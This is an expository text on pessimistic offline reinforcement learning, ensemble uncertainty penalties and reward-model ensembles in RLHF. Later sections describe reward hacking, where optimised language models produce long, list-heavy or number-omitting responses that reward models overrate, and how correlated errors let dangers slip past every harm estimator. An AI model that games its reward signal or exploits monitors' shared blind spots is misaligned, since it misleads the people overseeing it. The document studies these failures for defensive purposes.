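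So the data have to cover only one good policy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) lists the assumptions that such theories make about the data, from strong to weak. The strongest requires the dataset to include every action in every situation that any policy could reach. The weakest requires it to include whatever one optimal policy would do, and Yin and colleagues consider this arguably the least a learner needs to estimate the best achievable value accurately. Under this assumption, a system can also outperform the people it learned from. If doctors usually chose a poor treatment but chose a good one often enough to leave clear evidence, the system can learn to choose the good one every time.

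Valid penalties are hard to obtain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the algorithm needs a reliable error bound for each combination of situation and action. Jin and colleagues construct such bounds for tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, but a neural network's estimates don't come with these bounds.

### The worst model that fits the data

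Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply maxmin to whole models instead of using separate error bounds. Their algorithm finds the model that best fits the data, then keeps every model whose predictions are close to that model's on average over the situations in the dataset. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across the models it kept.

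The axioms for maxmin leave the set of models open, but here the data narrow it down. Uehara and Sun set the permitted distance so that the true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof then resembles the one for the repair procedures. The worst-case value of a policy is probably no higher than its true value, so the learner's shortfall against any other policy is at most the amount by which it undervalues that other policy. With n observations and M models, this is at most

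c/(1 − γ)² × √(C × ln(c′M/δ)/n)

where γ is the discount factor and c and c′ are constants. The number C measures how well the data cover the other policy. It is large if models could agree on the data and still make very different predictions about the situations that policy would reach.

Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The number of models matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand models to a million raises the bound by at most about 41%. The learner can therefore consider a very large class of models, which makes the theorem's assumption that the class includes the true model more plausible. The guardrail theorems made the same assumption.

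Since the learner compares whole models, it doesn't have to combine the worst parts of different ones, the way planners for robust Markov decision processes do. But Uehara and Sun call the search for the best worst-case policy computationally inefficient. They also propose a Bayesian learner that needs no explicit pessimism.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

These guarantees show that pessimism works when the data cover a good policy, but they don't show that other rules do worse. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules on problems like the choice of repair procedure. Each rule scores an action by its average reward plus α/√n, where α is negative for a pessimistic rule, zero for a neutral one and positive for an optimistic one.

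They found that all three are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, provided that α isn't too large in either direction. This means that no rule has a much smaller worst-case shortfall than these three. The worst case depends mainly on the action with the least data, and for every rule there is some problem where the limited data on that action leads to a poor choice.

For example, the choice might be between a procedure with 100 recorded uses and a true average of 1, and a procedure with a single recorded use and a true average of either 0 or 2. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse procedure when α is −2, 0 or 2.

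| True average of the barely tested procedure | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 16% | 79% |
| 2 | 79% | 16% | 0.3% |

The pessimistic rule almost never chooses a bad procedure but usually misses a good one, and the optimistic rule does the reverse. The neutral rule has the best worst case here. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem, because any rule that does very well on some problem does far worse than necessary on another.

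Pessimism does have an advantage when there are many actions. Suppose a dataset covers five of ten actions thoroughly and the other five barely, and every choice of five is equally likely. Xiao and colleagues' results imply that the pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic one in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases, the exception being when the well-covered actions are the five worst. In their simulations, pessimism won on a growing share of problems as the number of actions increased. It may do even better on real datasets, because the people who produced them were usually trying to choose well.

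Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism more formally with a different standard, which divides each rule's shortfall by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value even when you already know which action is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, while the other two can be arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues use a similar standard to prove that their algorithm is nearly optimal for linear tasks, so the two papers don't conflict.

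The conclusion is partly built into the new standard. The standard penalizes a rule for choosing a bad action when the data cover the best action well, but not for missing a good action that the data barely cover. That priority is sensible if the bad action could do serious harm and the missed benefit is modest, but it comes from the decision maker's values, not statistics.

If the system has a trustworthy prior, it may not need a penalty. Suppose it knows that procedures' true average rewards vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule then shrinks a single reward of 1.5 to an estimate of 0.3, but barely changes the estimate for the well-tested procedure. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that choosing the highest such estimate gives the smallest shortfall on average over the prior, so a pessimistic rule can't do better by that measure.

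### Penalties from an ensemble

In complicated tasks, learning algorithms often use an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can be used in place of a proper error bound.

In some methods, each member of the ensemble predicts what an action will do. MOPO, a 2020 method, measures how uncertain these predictions are and subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. A plan that passes through unfamiliar situations therefore looks less rewarding.

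*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon et al., 2021) uses networks that directly estimate an action's value, which is the total future reward it leads to. The paper's method, SAC-N, extends the standard SAC algorithm by taking the lowest of N networks' estimates instead of the lower of two. It uses this minimum both to choose actions and to train the networks.

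They tested it on D4RL, a set of benchmarks that includes training simulated robots to walk or hop using recorded data. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert that learned by practising in the simulator.

| Dataset | Copying the recorded behaviour | SAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, all of an expert's training data | 62.9 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| Halfcheetah, expert behaviour only | 91.8 | −0.8 | 105.2 |
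| Hopper, mediocre behaviour | 54.1 | 0.8 | 100.3 |
| Average of 18 datasets | 49.9 | 16.2 | 84.5 |

The first dataset records everything an expert did while it was learning, including its mistakes, and SAC does well on it without extra pessimism. The second contains only good behaviour, so SAC has no data on bad actions, overestimates some of them and does no better than chance. This fits the theory, in which pessimism matters most when the data cover a narrow range of behaviour.

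Pessimism was less successful with very little data. In one task, a simulated hand had to learn to align a pen from 25 human demonstrations. SAC-N scored 9.5, while copying the demonstrations scored 25.8.

SAC-N can also need a very large ensemble, such as the 500 networks required for the hopper result in the table. An and colleagues traced this to networks whose estimates respond in the same way to small changes in an action. If the networks agree about an action in the data, and their estimates change at the same rate in some direction, they will also agree about untested actions in that direction, so the minimum barely penalises those actions.

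A variant called EDAC adds a training term that pushes the networks' rates of change apart. It needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks, averaged 85.2 over the 18 datasets, and scored 52.1 on the pen task. These scores are from 2021, so they are evidence of what pessimism added to the methods of that time, not of how the methods rank today. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes both SAC-N and EDAC in detail and notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble.

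### How pessimistic is the minimum?

How cautious it is to take the lowest estimate depends on the number of estimates. If the networks' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest one tends to be further below the mean when there are more of them. The last column below applies this to an action whose estimates have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Number of networks | Average distance of the minimum below the mean | Average score of the action |
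|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | −1.2 |
| 500 | 3.04 standard deviations | −7.1 |

If refusing is worth 0, a system that used these average scores would act with five or fewer networks and refuse with six or more, even though the evidence about the action is the same in every row. A designer who enlarges the ensemble to measure uncertainty more precisely therefore also makes the system more cautious, perhaps unintentionally.

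This differs from applying maxmin to a list of models, where a second copy of a model changes nothing. The members of an ensemble are more like a random sample of models. In the three-model example, suppose each member is drawn at random from the three models according to their weights. The model that gives a 30% probability of harm has a weight of 0.1, so each member has a 10% chance of being that model. The chance that at least one member is that model is 19% with two members (1 − 0.9²), 65% with ten and almost 100% with 500. A larger ensemble therefore lets less probable models affect the decision.

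A designer can add networks without making the system more pessimistic. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) points out that the lower of two estimates equals their average minus half the distance between them. With more networks, the system can subtract half the average distance between pairs of estimates. The penalty still averages about 0.56 standard deviations, and adding networks only makes its estimate more accurate.

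One half may not always be the right multiplier. Cetin and Celiktutan measured how far value estimates differed from the rewards that agents actually received. The error varied between tasks and stages of training, and even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. They conclude that no fixed penalty suits every case, so their method adjusts the penalty during training. But they studied online learners, and an offline learner can't check its estimates against the results of its own actions.

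### Shared and independent targets

Two ensembles of the same size with the same penalty can behave very differently, depending on when the designer applies it. A network learns the value of an action from a *target*, which is the immediate reward plus an estimated value for the next situation. In SAC-N, all the networks share one pessimistic target, based on the lowest of their estimates. The alternative is to give each network an *independent* target based on its own estimate and apply the penalty only when the system chooses an action.

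With shared targets, the learner applies a penalty at every step, and the penalties add up. With independent targets, each network accumulates its own errors over the whole path, and the learner bases the penalty on how much the networks disagree at the end. Suppose each of ten steps adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is one standard deviation, and there is no discounting. The total penalty is then 10 with shared targets but about 3.2, the square root of 10, with independent targets, because some of the errors cancel out.

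Shared targets can also make the learner optimistic. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves this for idealised, infinitely wide networks. A network generalises, so training it to give a lower value in one situation can raise its value in another. Suppose the estimate for situation A depends on the estimate for situation B with a weight of −0.5. The error that arises at A has a standard deviation of 1, and the error at B has a standard deviation of 4. With shared targets, the penalty at A is 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1, which is a bonus. With independent targets and independent errors, the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined error, √(1² + (0.5 × 4)²), or about 2.2. A standard deviation can't be negative, so independent targets never turn a penalty into a bonus.

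Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this could happen outside the idealised case by generating small random datasets and using simple linear estimators. In 221 of 1,000 runs, shared targets gave at least one situation a bonus instead of a penalty. The datasets were artificial, so the result doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

The benchmark tests of a method called MSG are better evidence. MSG trains each network on its own targets and scores an action by the networks' average estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The tests compared it with two versions that used shared targets and differed by only two lines of code. In the hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, with a reward only at the end. The recorded data contained wandering paths, so the robot had to piece together a route that might not appear in any single recording.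 Both shared-target versions failed completely, whether they used 4 networks or 64. MSG with 64 networks scored about 72 on each of the two largest mazes, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 40 and 48.

The results were less clear-cut on the walking and hopping tasks. With 4 networks, shared targets based on the minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, they did significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance didn't change. An and colleagues had obtained excellent scores on similar tasks with shared targets, but they chose the ensemble size for each dataset. So shared targets can work, though they seem to need more careful tuning.

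Independent networks also slow training. With 64 of them, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by having ensemble members share most of their parameters, but these ensembles were unreliable in the mazes. The members of any ensemble can also make the same error, and their disagreement won't reveal it.

MSG alone did not work well enough on some datasets. When the data contained only expert behaviour, the networks had no examples of what bad actions lead to, and their disagreement was a poor guide. For such data, Ghasemipour and colleagues added a second penalty, which lowers the estimated value of the policy's own actions relative to those in the data.

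They tuned both penalties for each task and reported the best results, which in the mazes usually came from a penalty of 4 or 8 standard deviations. To find the best setting, they had to run the trained policies in the simulator. A hospital that learned a treatment policy from its records couldn't do the same without trying the candidate policies on patients.

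## An offline learner trained without pessimism

The learners in the previous section never revise their policy once it is in use, so avoiding uncertain actions is a sensible default for them. A system that keeps learning while in use can also try an uncertain action, see what happens, and stop if the result is bad.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) gave this idea a Bayesian form in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. Their ideal learner is ambiguity neutral and seeks the policy with the highest average return across the models that fit the data. That policy can depend on everything the system has seen since it started. They showed that the best policy usually needs this memory, and that a pessimistic policy without it can do arbitrarily badly when judged by the same average return.

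Suppose a system has 100 repairs to carry out. The old procedure works half the time. A new one works either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Without memory, the system can expect 50 successes whichever procedure it uses. With memory, it can try the new procedure ten times and keep it only if at least six of those repairs work. It can then expect about 79 successes if the new procedure is good and 47 if it is bad, or 63 on average. A maxmin system sticks to the old procedure because it compares only the worst cases, and 50 successes is better than 47.

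### A bandit with one untested arm

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) built a practical system on this principle in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They called it NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian", and introduced the idea with a two-armed bandit. Their dataset recorded 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which gave a reward half the time, and none of the second. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first.

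They then trained several agents on the ensemble, with penalties of different sizes for disagreement, and one agent with no penalty. In the tests, the second arm won 1%, 30%, 55%, 70% or 99% of the time, and each episode lasted 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty, an agent pulled the first arm every time and won about half its pulls, even when the second arm almost always won. The agent without a penalty tried the second arm briefly, then committed to whichever arm seemed better. It won slightly less often than the heavily penalized agent when the second arm was worse, and much more often when the second arm was much better.

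Ni and colleagues also proved that a neutral learner can beat a worst-case learner by a definite margin. They did so by constructing a problem in which the data rarely cover the better arm, so the proof shows only that pessimism is sometimes a mistake.

### A hundred models and a memory

For harder tasks, NEUBAY trains 128 neural networks to predict what each action will lead to, then keeps the 100 that best predict data held back from training. It weights these models equally, as a rough substitute for Bayesian weights. To train its policy, the learner picks one model, starts from a recorded situation and simulates what would happen next. It uses the same model throughout a simulation because the real world also has one fixed set of dynamics, which the system has to identify. Over many simulations, a network with memory learns to earn as much reward as it can in whichever model is being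 used. Once the system is in use, only the contents of the network's memory change.

Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimation. After simulating H steps, the learner values the first action at

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (estimated value of the situation reached)

The final estimate is the part most likely to be too high, and its influence shrinks as the simulation gets longer. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 90% of its full value after 10 steps but less than 8% after 256. On one dataset from the hopping robot, raising the limit to 256 steps increased NEUBAY's score to 95.1, from 3.8 when every simulation stopped after 10.

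Errors in a model's predictions build up over long simulations, so NEUBAY ends a simulation when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The learner still adds its own estimate of what would have followed, so stopping early isn't a penalty. But the learner gets little practice in the situations where its models disagree most. NEUBAY also trains on the lower of two value estimates, which is a mildly pessimistic step taken from standard methods, so "without pessimism" means only that it doesn't subtract anything for disagreement among its models.

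Other methods combine these ingredients differently. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole episodes and, according to Ni and colleagues, still penalises uncertainty, so pessimism can also work with long simulations. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the uncertainty penalty but penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is another form of caution.

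### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on four groups of simulated robot tasks. One group, NeoRL, consists of walking and running tasks whose data cover a narrower range of behaviour than D4RL's. In another, Adroit, a robotic hand manipulates objects.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method that learns models |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
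| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY came close to the best method and beat EDAC, the ensemble method from the previous section, which averaged 76.0. It did much worse in the mazes, scoring 0.0 and 0.5 on the two largest, where the best method scored about 60. With no reward to guide it before it reached the goal, NEUBAY's robot often stayed near the start or ran into walls.

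NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets. Ni and colleagues also counted it among the best when a statistical test could not distinguish its score from the highest. It met this standard on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. Erratic results make it easier for a method to meet this standard. For example, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 on data from a randomly hopping robot, with a standard deviation of 28.5 across six runs, so the test could not distinguish its score from the best score of 33.4.

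The pattern still makes sense. If the recorded behaviour is poor, better actions are probably missing from the data, so a system has more to gain by trying them. The theoretical case for pessimism is strongest when the data are narrow. Narrow data also make it harder to learn a set of models that represents the real uncertainty, which Ni and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for NEUBAY's weaker results.

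### Putting the penalty back

The methods in that comparison differ in many ways besides pessimism, so a cleaner test is to change only NEUBAY's reward by adding a penalty. Ni and colleagues did this by subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from each simulated reward. The averages for the last two groups leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Penalty coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
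|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL locomotion, small penalties barely changed the average and large ones clearly lowered it. In the other groups, every penalty lowered the average. The test slightly favours having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without one.

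The coefficient had large effects on individual tasks that the averages don't show. On hopper data from a mediocre policy, a coefficient of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but on the equivalent data for a two-legged walker, it lowered the score from 106.4 to 77.9. On the random hopper data, a coefficient of 0.04 raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2. On a pen-alignment task learned from human demonstrations, a coefficient of 1 raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9.

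Choosing the best of the five coefficients separately for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average score of about 87, higher than any method in the comparison. Part of that gain is luck from picking the highest of five noisy scores. Even so, the results suggest that the right amount of pessimism varies widely between tasks, and that zero is reasonable for many of them. They are poor evidence that penalties are useless in general.

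### When a mistake can be undone

It is less clear how much NEUBAY gained from learning during use. Ni and colleagues trained a version without memory, which can't learn this way. Its average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, and on NeoRL it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. But in the mazes it fell from 43.2 to 1.3, probably because the robot has to work out the layout as it goes. So most of the walking and running results show that a learner can do without a penalty if its simulations are long enough, but they provide little evidence about the benefits of trying uncertain actions. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where a system can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalty when safety is critical.

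Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the general case for learning during use. Too much pessimism in training can rule out an action so firmly that the system never learns it is good. They think a system should explore when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action. They accept that pessimism suits high-stakes uses and that even a system that adapts may still need some.

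To see what this means for harm, suppose the pessimistic model in the three-model example has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the other two models' weights stay in a 2-to-1 ratio, and the system has up to 100 opportunities to act.

| Plan | 1% model | 5% model | 30% model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act once | 9 | 5 | −20 | −3.4 |
| Act 100 times | 900 | 500 | −2,000 | −340 |
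| Act until the first harm | 571 | 99 | −67 | 221 |

Acting once isn't worthwhile on average, and neither is acting 100 times regardless of the results. But acting until the first harm is well worth it, because the plan lasts 63 actions on average if the 1% model is true and only about three if the 30% model is. An averaging system would adopt this plan, but a maxmin system would refuse it because it loses 67 in the worst case.

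The plan works because one harm is a loss of only 100 and the system can stop afterwards. If the harm were instead the destruction of a company's only copy of its records, a loss of 10,000, the plan would be worth about −5,700 even under the 1% model, so the averaging system would refuse too.

Reversibility matters most when the weights are wrong. If a system gives far too little weight to the 30% model and the harm is reversible, it can detect the mistake after a few actions and only modest harm. If the first harm is the disaster, it detects the mistake too late, so the weights have to be good enough before it acts. Doubts about the weights are then a reason for extra caution that doesn't apply when the system can recover.

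The penalty sweep is weak evidence that pessimism helps most when a mistake leaves no chance to recover. Every gain of more than 4 points from a penalty came on a hopper, walker or pen task, and these can end early when the robot fails. The running robot's tasks never end early, and no penalty improved its score by much more than 3 points. The evidence is weak because penalties also did badly on several tasks that can end early.

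A system can't learn from harm it never observes, even if the harm is reversible. Someone who receives bad medical advice may not come back to report the result, and the system would then go on giving the same advice. Running many copies would also multiply the harm, because NEUBAY's memory covers only its current episode. If a thousand copies of such a system followed the plan in the table, each would run its own trial. If the 30% model were true, they would cause about a thousand harms before they all stopped, unless they could share what they had learned.

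## Reward-model ensembles and errors that all models share

Developers of language models usually can't write down the reward they want, so they train a second network to estimate it. This *reward model* scores responses to a prompt. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A response that scores 2 points higher than another therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred.

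In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, training changes the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a relative-entropy penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Both methods search for high scores, and some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. A harder search finds more of these responses, as with the barely tested repair procedures in offline learning. As the search intensifies, true quality typically rises for a while and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *reward overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated responses among the effects.

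### Five reward models and a "gold" one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble of reward models would prevent this. Following an earlier design, they used a large "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It chose one response from each pair, and they trained much smaller reward models on those choices. They optimised against the small models and used the gold model to measure the true result. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's choices in some runs.

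Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. Of the three, only the mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy data.

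Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also took a small relative-entropy penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy data, disagreement among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean reward, but only about 20% when it penalised variance. Maximising the mean had evidently led the language model towards responses that only some members overrated.

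*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from the sure-equivalent formula of the exponential smooth ambiguity model, applied to the members' scores with equal weights. The formula approaches the mean as t approaches zero and the minimum as t grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it exactly matches the variance penalty with a multiplier of t/2.

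Otherwise the variance penalty can produce a score lower than any member's. Suppose eight members score a response at 2 and two score it at −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With t = 4, the full formula gives −0.6, but the variance penalty gives 1.4 − 2 × 1.44, or about −1.5.

### When every member makes the same mistake

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again varying the seed. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But given a set of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

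An ensemble can benefit from such differences. On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with shared pretraining, and to 90% for five with separate pretraining. Taking the mean of the members' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse overall.

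Eisenstein and colleagues also had to make the reward models' scores comparable before taking a minimum. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of a model's scores for a prompt, because adding 10 to all of them doesn't change which response scores higher. If one model's scores were all much lower than the others', that model would supply the minimum for every response, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. The researchers therefore added a training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

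Even the ensembles with separate pretraining didn't prevent some reward hacks:

| Task | What happened during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Answers in list format rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries of forum posts | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of text shared with the post |
| Factually accurate summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

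The individual members showed much the same tendencies as the ensembles. In the summarisation data, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models scored longer summaries higher even at lengths far beyond those people had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate the same way.

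Coste and colleagues may have been more optimistic because their preference data came from a different source. Their gold model both supplied the training labels and judged the result, so a bias that human annotators share couldn't appear as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with their own evaluator, which had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble. They detected more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences.

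### Five estimators and one common cause

The same limit applies to estimates of harm. Suppose each of five estimators misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a system blocks an action if any of them reports danger. If the misses are independent, all five miss only 1 in 100,000 dangerous actions (0.1⁵).

Now suppose half of each estimator's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of danger missing from the data all five learned from. This cause is present in 5% of dangerous cases, and all five estimators miss the danger in those cases. In the other 95%, each estimator independently misses about 5.3% of dangers, so it still misses 10% overall. The last column of the table assumes that each estimator also independently reports danger in 10% of harmless cases.

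| Estimators | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the common cause | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 50 | Almost never | 5.0% | 99% |

Taking the worst of several harm estimates protects only against errors that not all the estimators share. At least one estimate has to be high when an action is dangerous. The guardrail theorems ensure this by assuming realizability, but nothing guarantees it for five networks trained on similar data. The second estimator removes nearly all the misses that an ensemble can remove, and later ones add false alarms and almost no protection.

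### Shared errors in current language models

Recent measurements suggest that the common-cause column is closer to reality. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Differences in item difficulty explained little of this.

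A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation.

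Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three estimators each miss half of all dangers. In one case, either exactly one misses or all three do, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In another, either none misses or exactly two do, again with four equally likely patterns. The misses of any two estimators are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three miss together 25% of the time in the first and never in the second.

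Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause like the one in the five-estimator example.

Some of the evidence on shared errors comes from majority votes, which fail more easily than a worst-case rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A rule that acts on a single dissenting model could therefore catch many errors that a vote would miss, but it would also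 act on every false alarm.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

An ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each score is the true quality plus an error. If the true quality of a response were 3 points lower and every judge's error 3 points higher, every score would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between them. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a check of the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

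Afrin and Shihab also compared several rules for combining the scores of five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each rule picked one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 13, a difference well within chance. Five judges did better than one, but combining their scores more pessimistically had no clear benefit. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so this was an unusually hard test of the judges.

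### Making the members differ

Because shared errors limit how much an ensemble can help, making its members less alike would be more useful than adding more of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but separate pretraining takes far more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, in which the members share most of one network and have separate output layers or small sets of added weights. It cites a comparison in which the added weights were more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. But members that share a pretrained network may also share its errors.

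Using models from different companies only slightly reduces the correlation between their errors. In a test of 15 models on mixed tasks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. Still, when the models were about equally good, an ensemble of varied models outperformed one with more correlated errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Developers who choose the most accurate available models for an ensemble may therefore be choosing models that tend to make the same errors.

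Developers could instead choose ensemble members by how independent their errors are. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a system to combine the forecasts of 15 models and examined the weight it gave each. The weights were moderately related to how independent a model's errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) and almost unrelated to its accuracy. To measure independence this way, developers need cases with known answers, which are scarce for rare or unprecedented harms.

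The most promising source of independence is a different kind of check, such as a program that runs code or a person who inspects the result, because it is less likely to share a language model's mistakes. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on the task where the nine models were worth 2.2. But people can also share a bias, such as the slight preference for longer summaries.

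### Pessimism without an ensemble

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share, so some recent methods penalise unusual responses instead. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N sampling can get worse as N grows. Their upper limit on its shortfall has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows with √N times the reward model's typical error, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates.

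Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws many responses, but it picks one at random instead of returning the one with the highest score. The probability of picking a response is proportional to its weight, which is (score − threshold)/β, or 0 if the score is below the threshold. The method sets the threshold so that the average weight is 1. A larger β keeps the choice closer to what the language model would normally write.

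For example, suppose 10% of a model's responses are good and score 0.6, and 89.9% are mediocre and score 0.4. The remaining 0.1% are bad, but the reward model mistakenly gives them a score of 1.

| Method | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random response | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Best of 50 | 94.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Best of 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Best of 5,000 | 0.7% | 0% | 99.3% |
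| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.02, very large sample | 97.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

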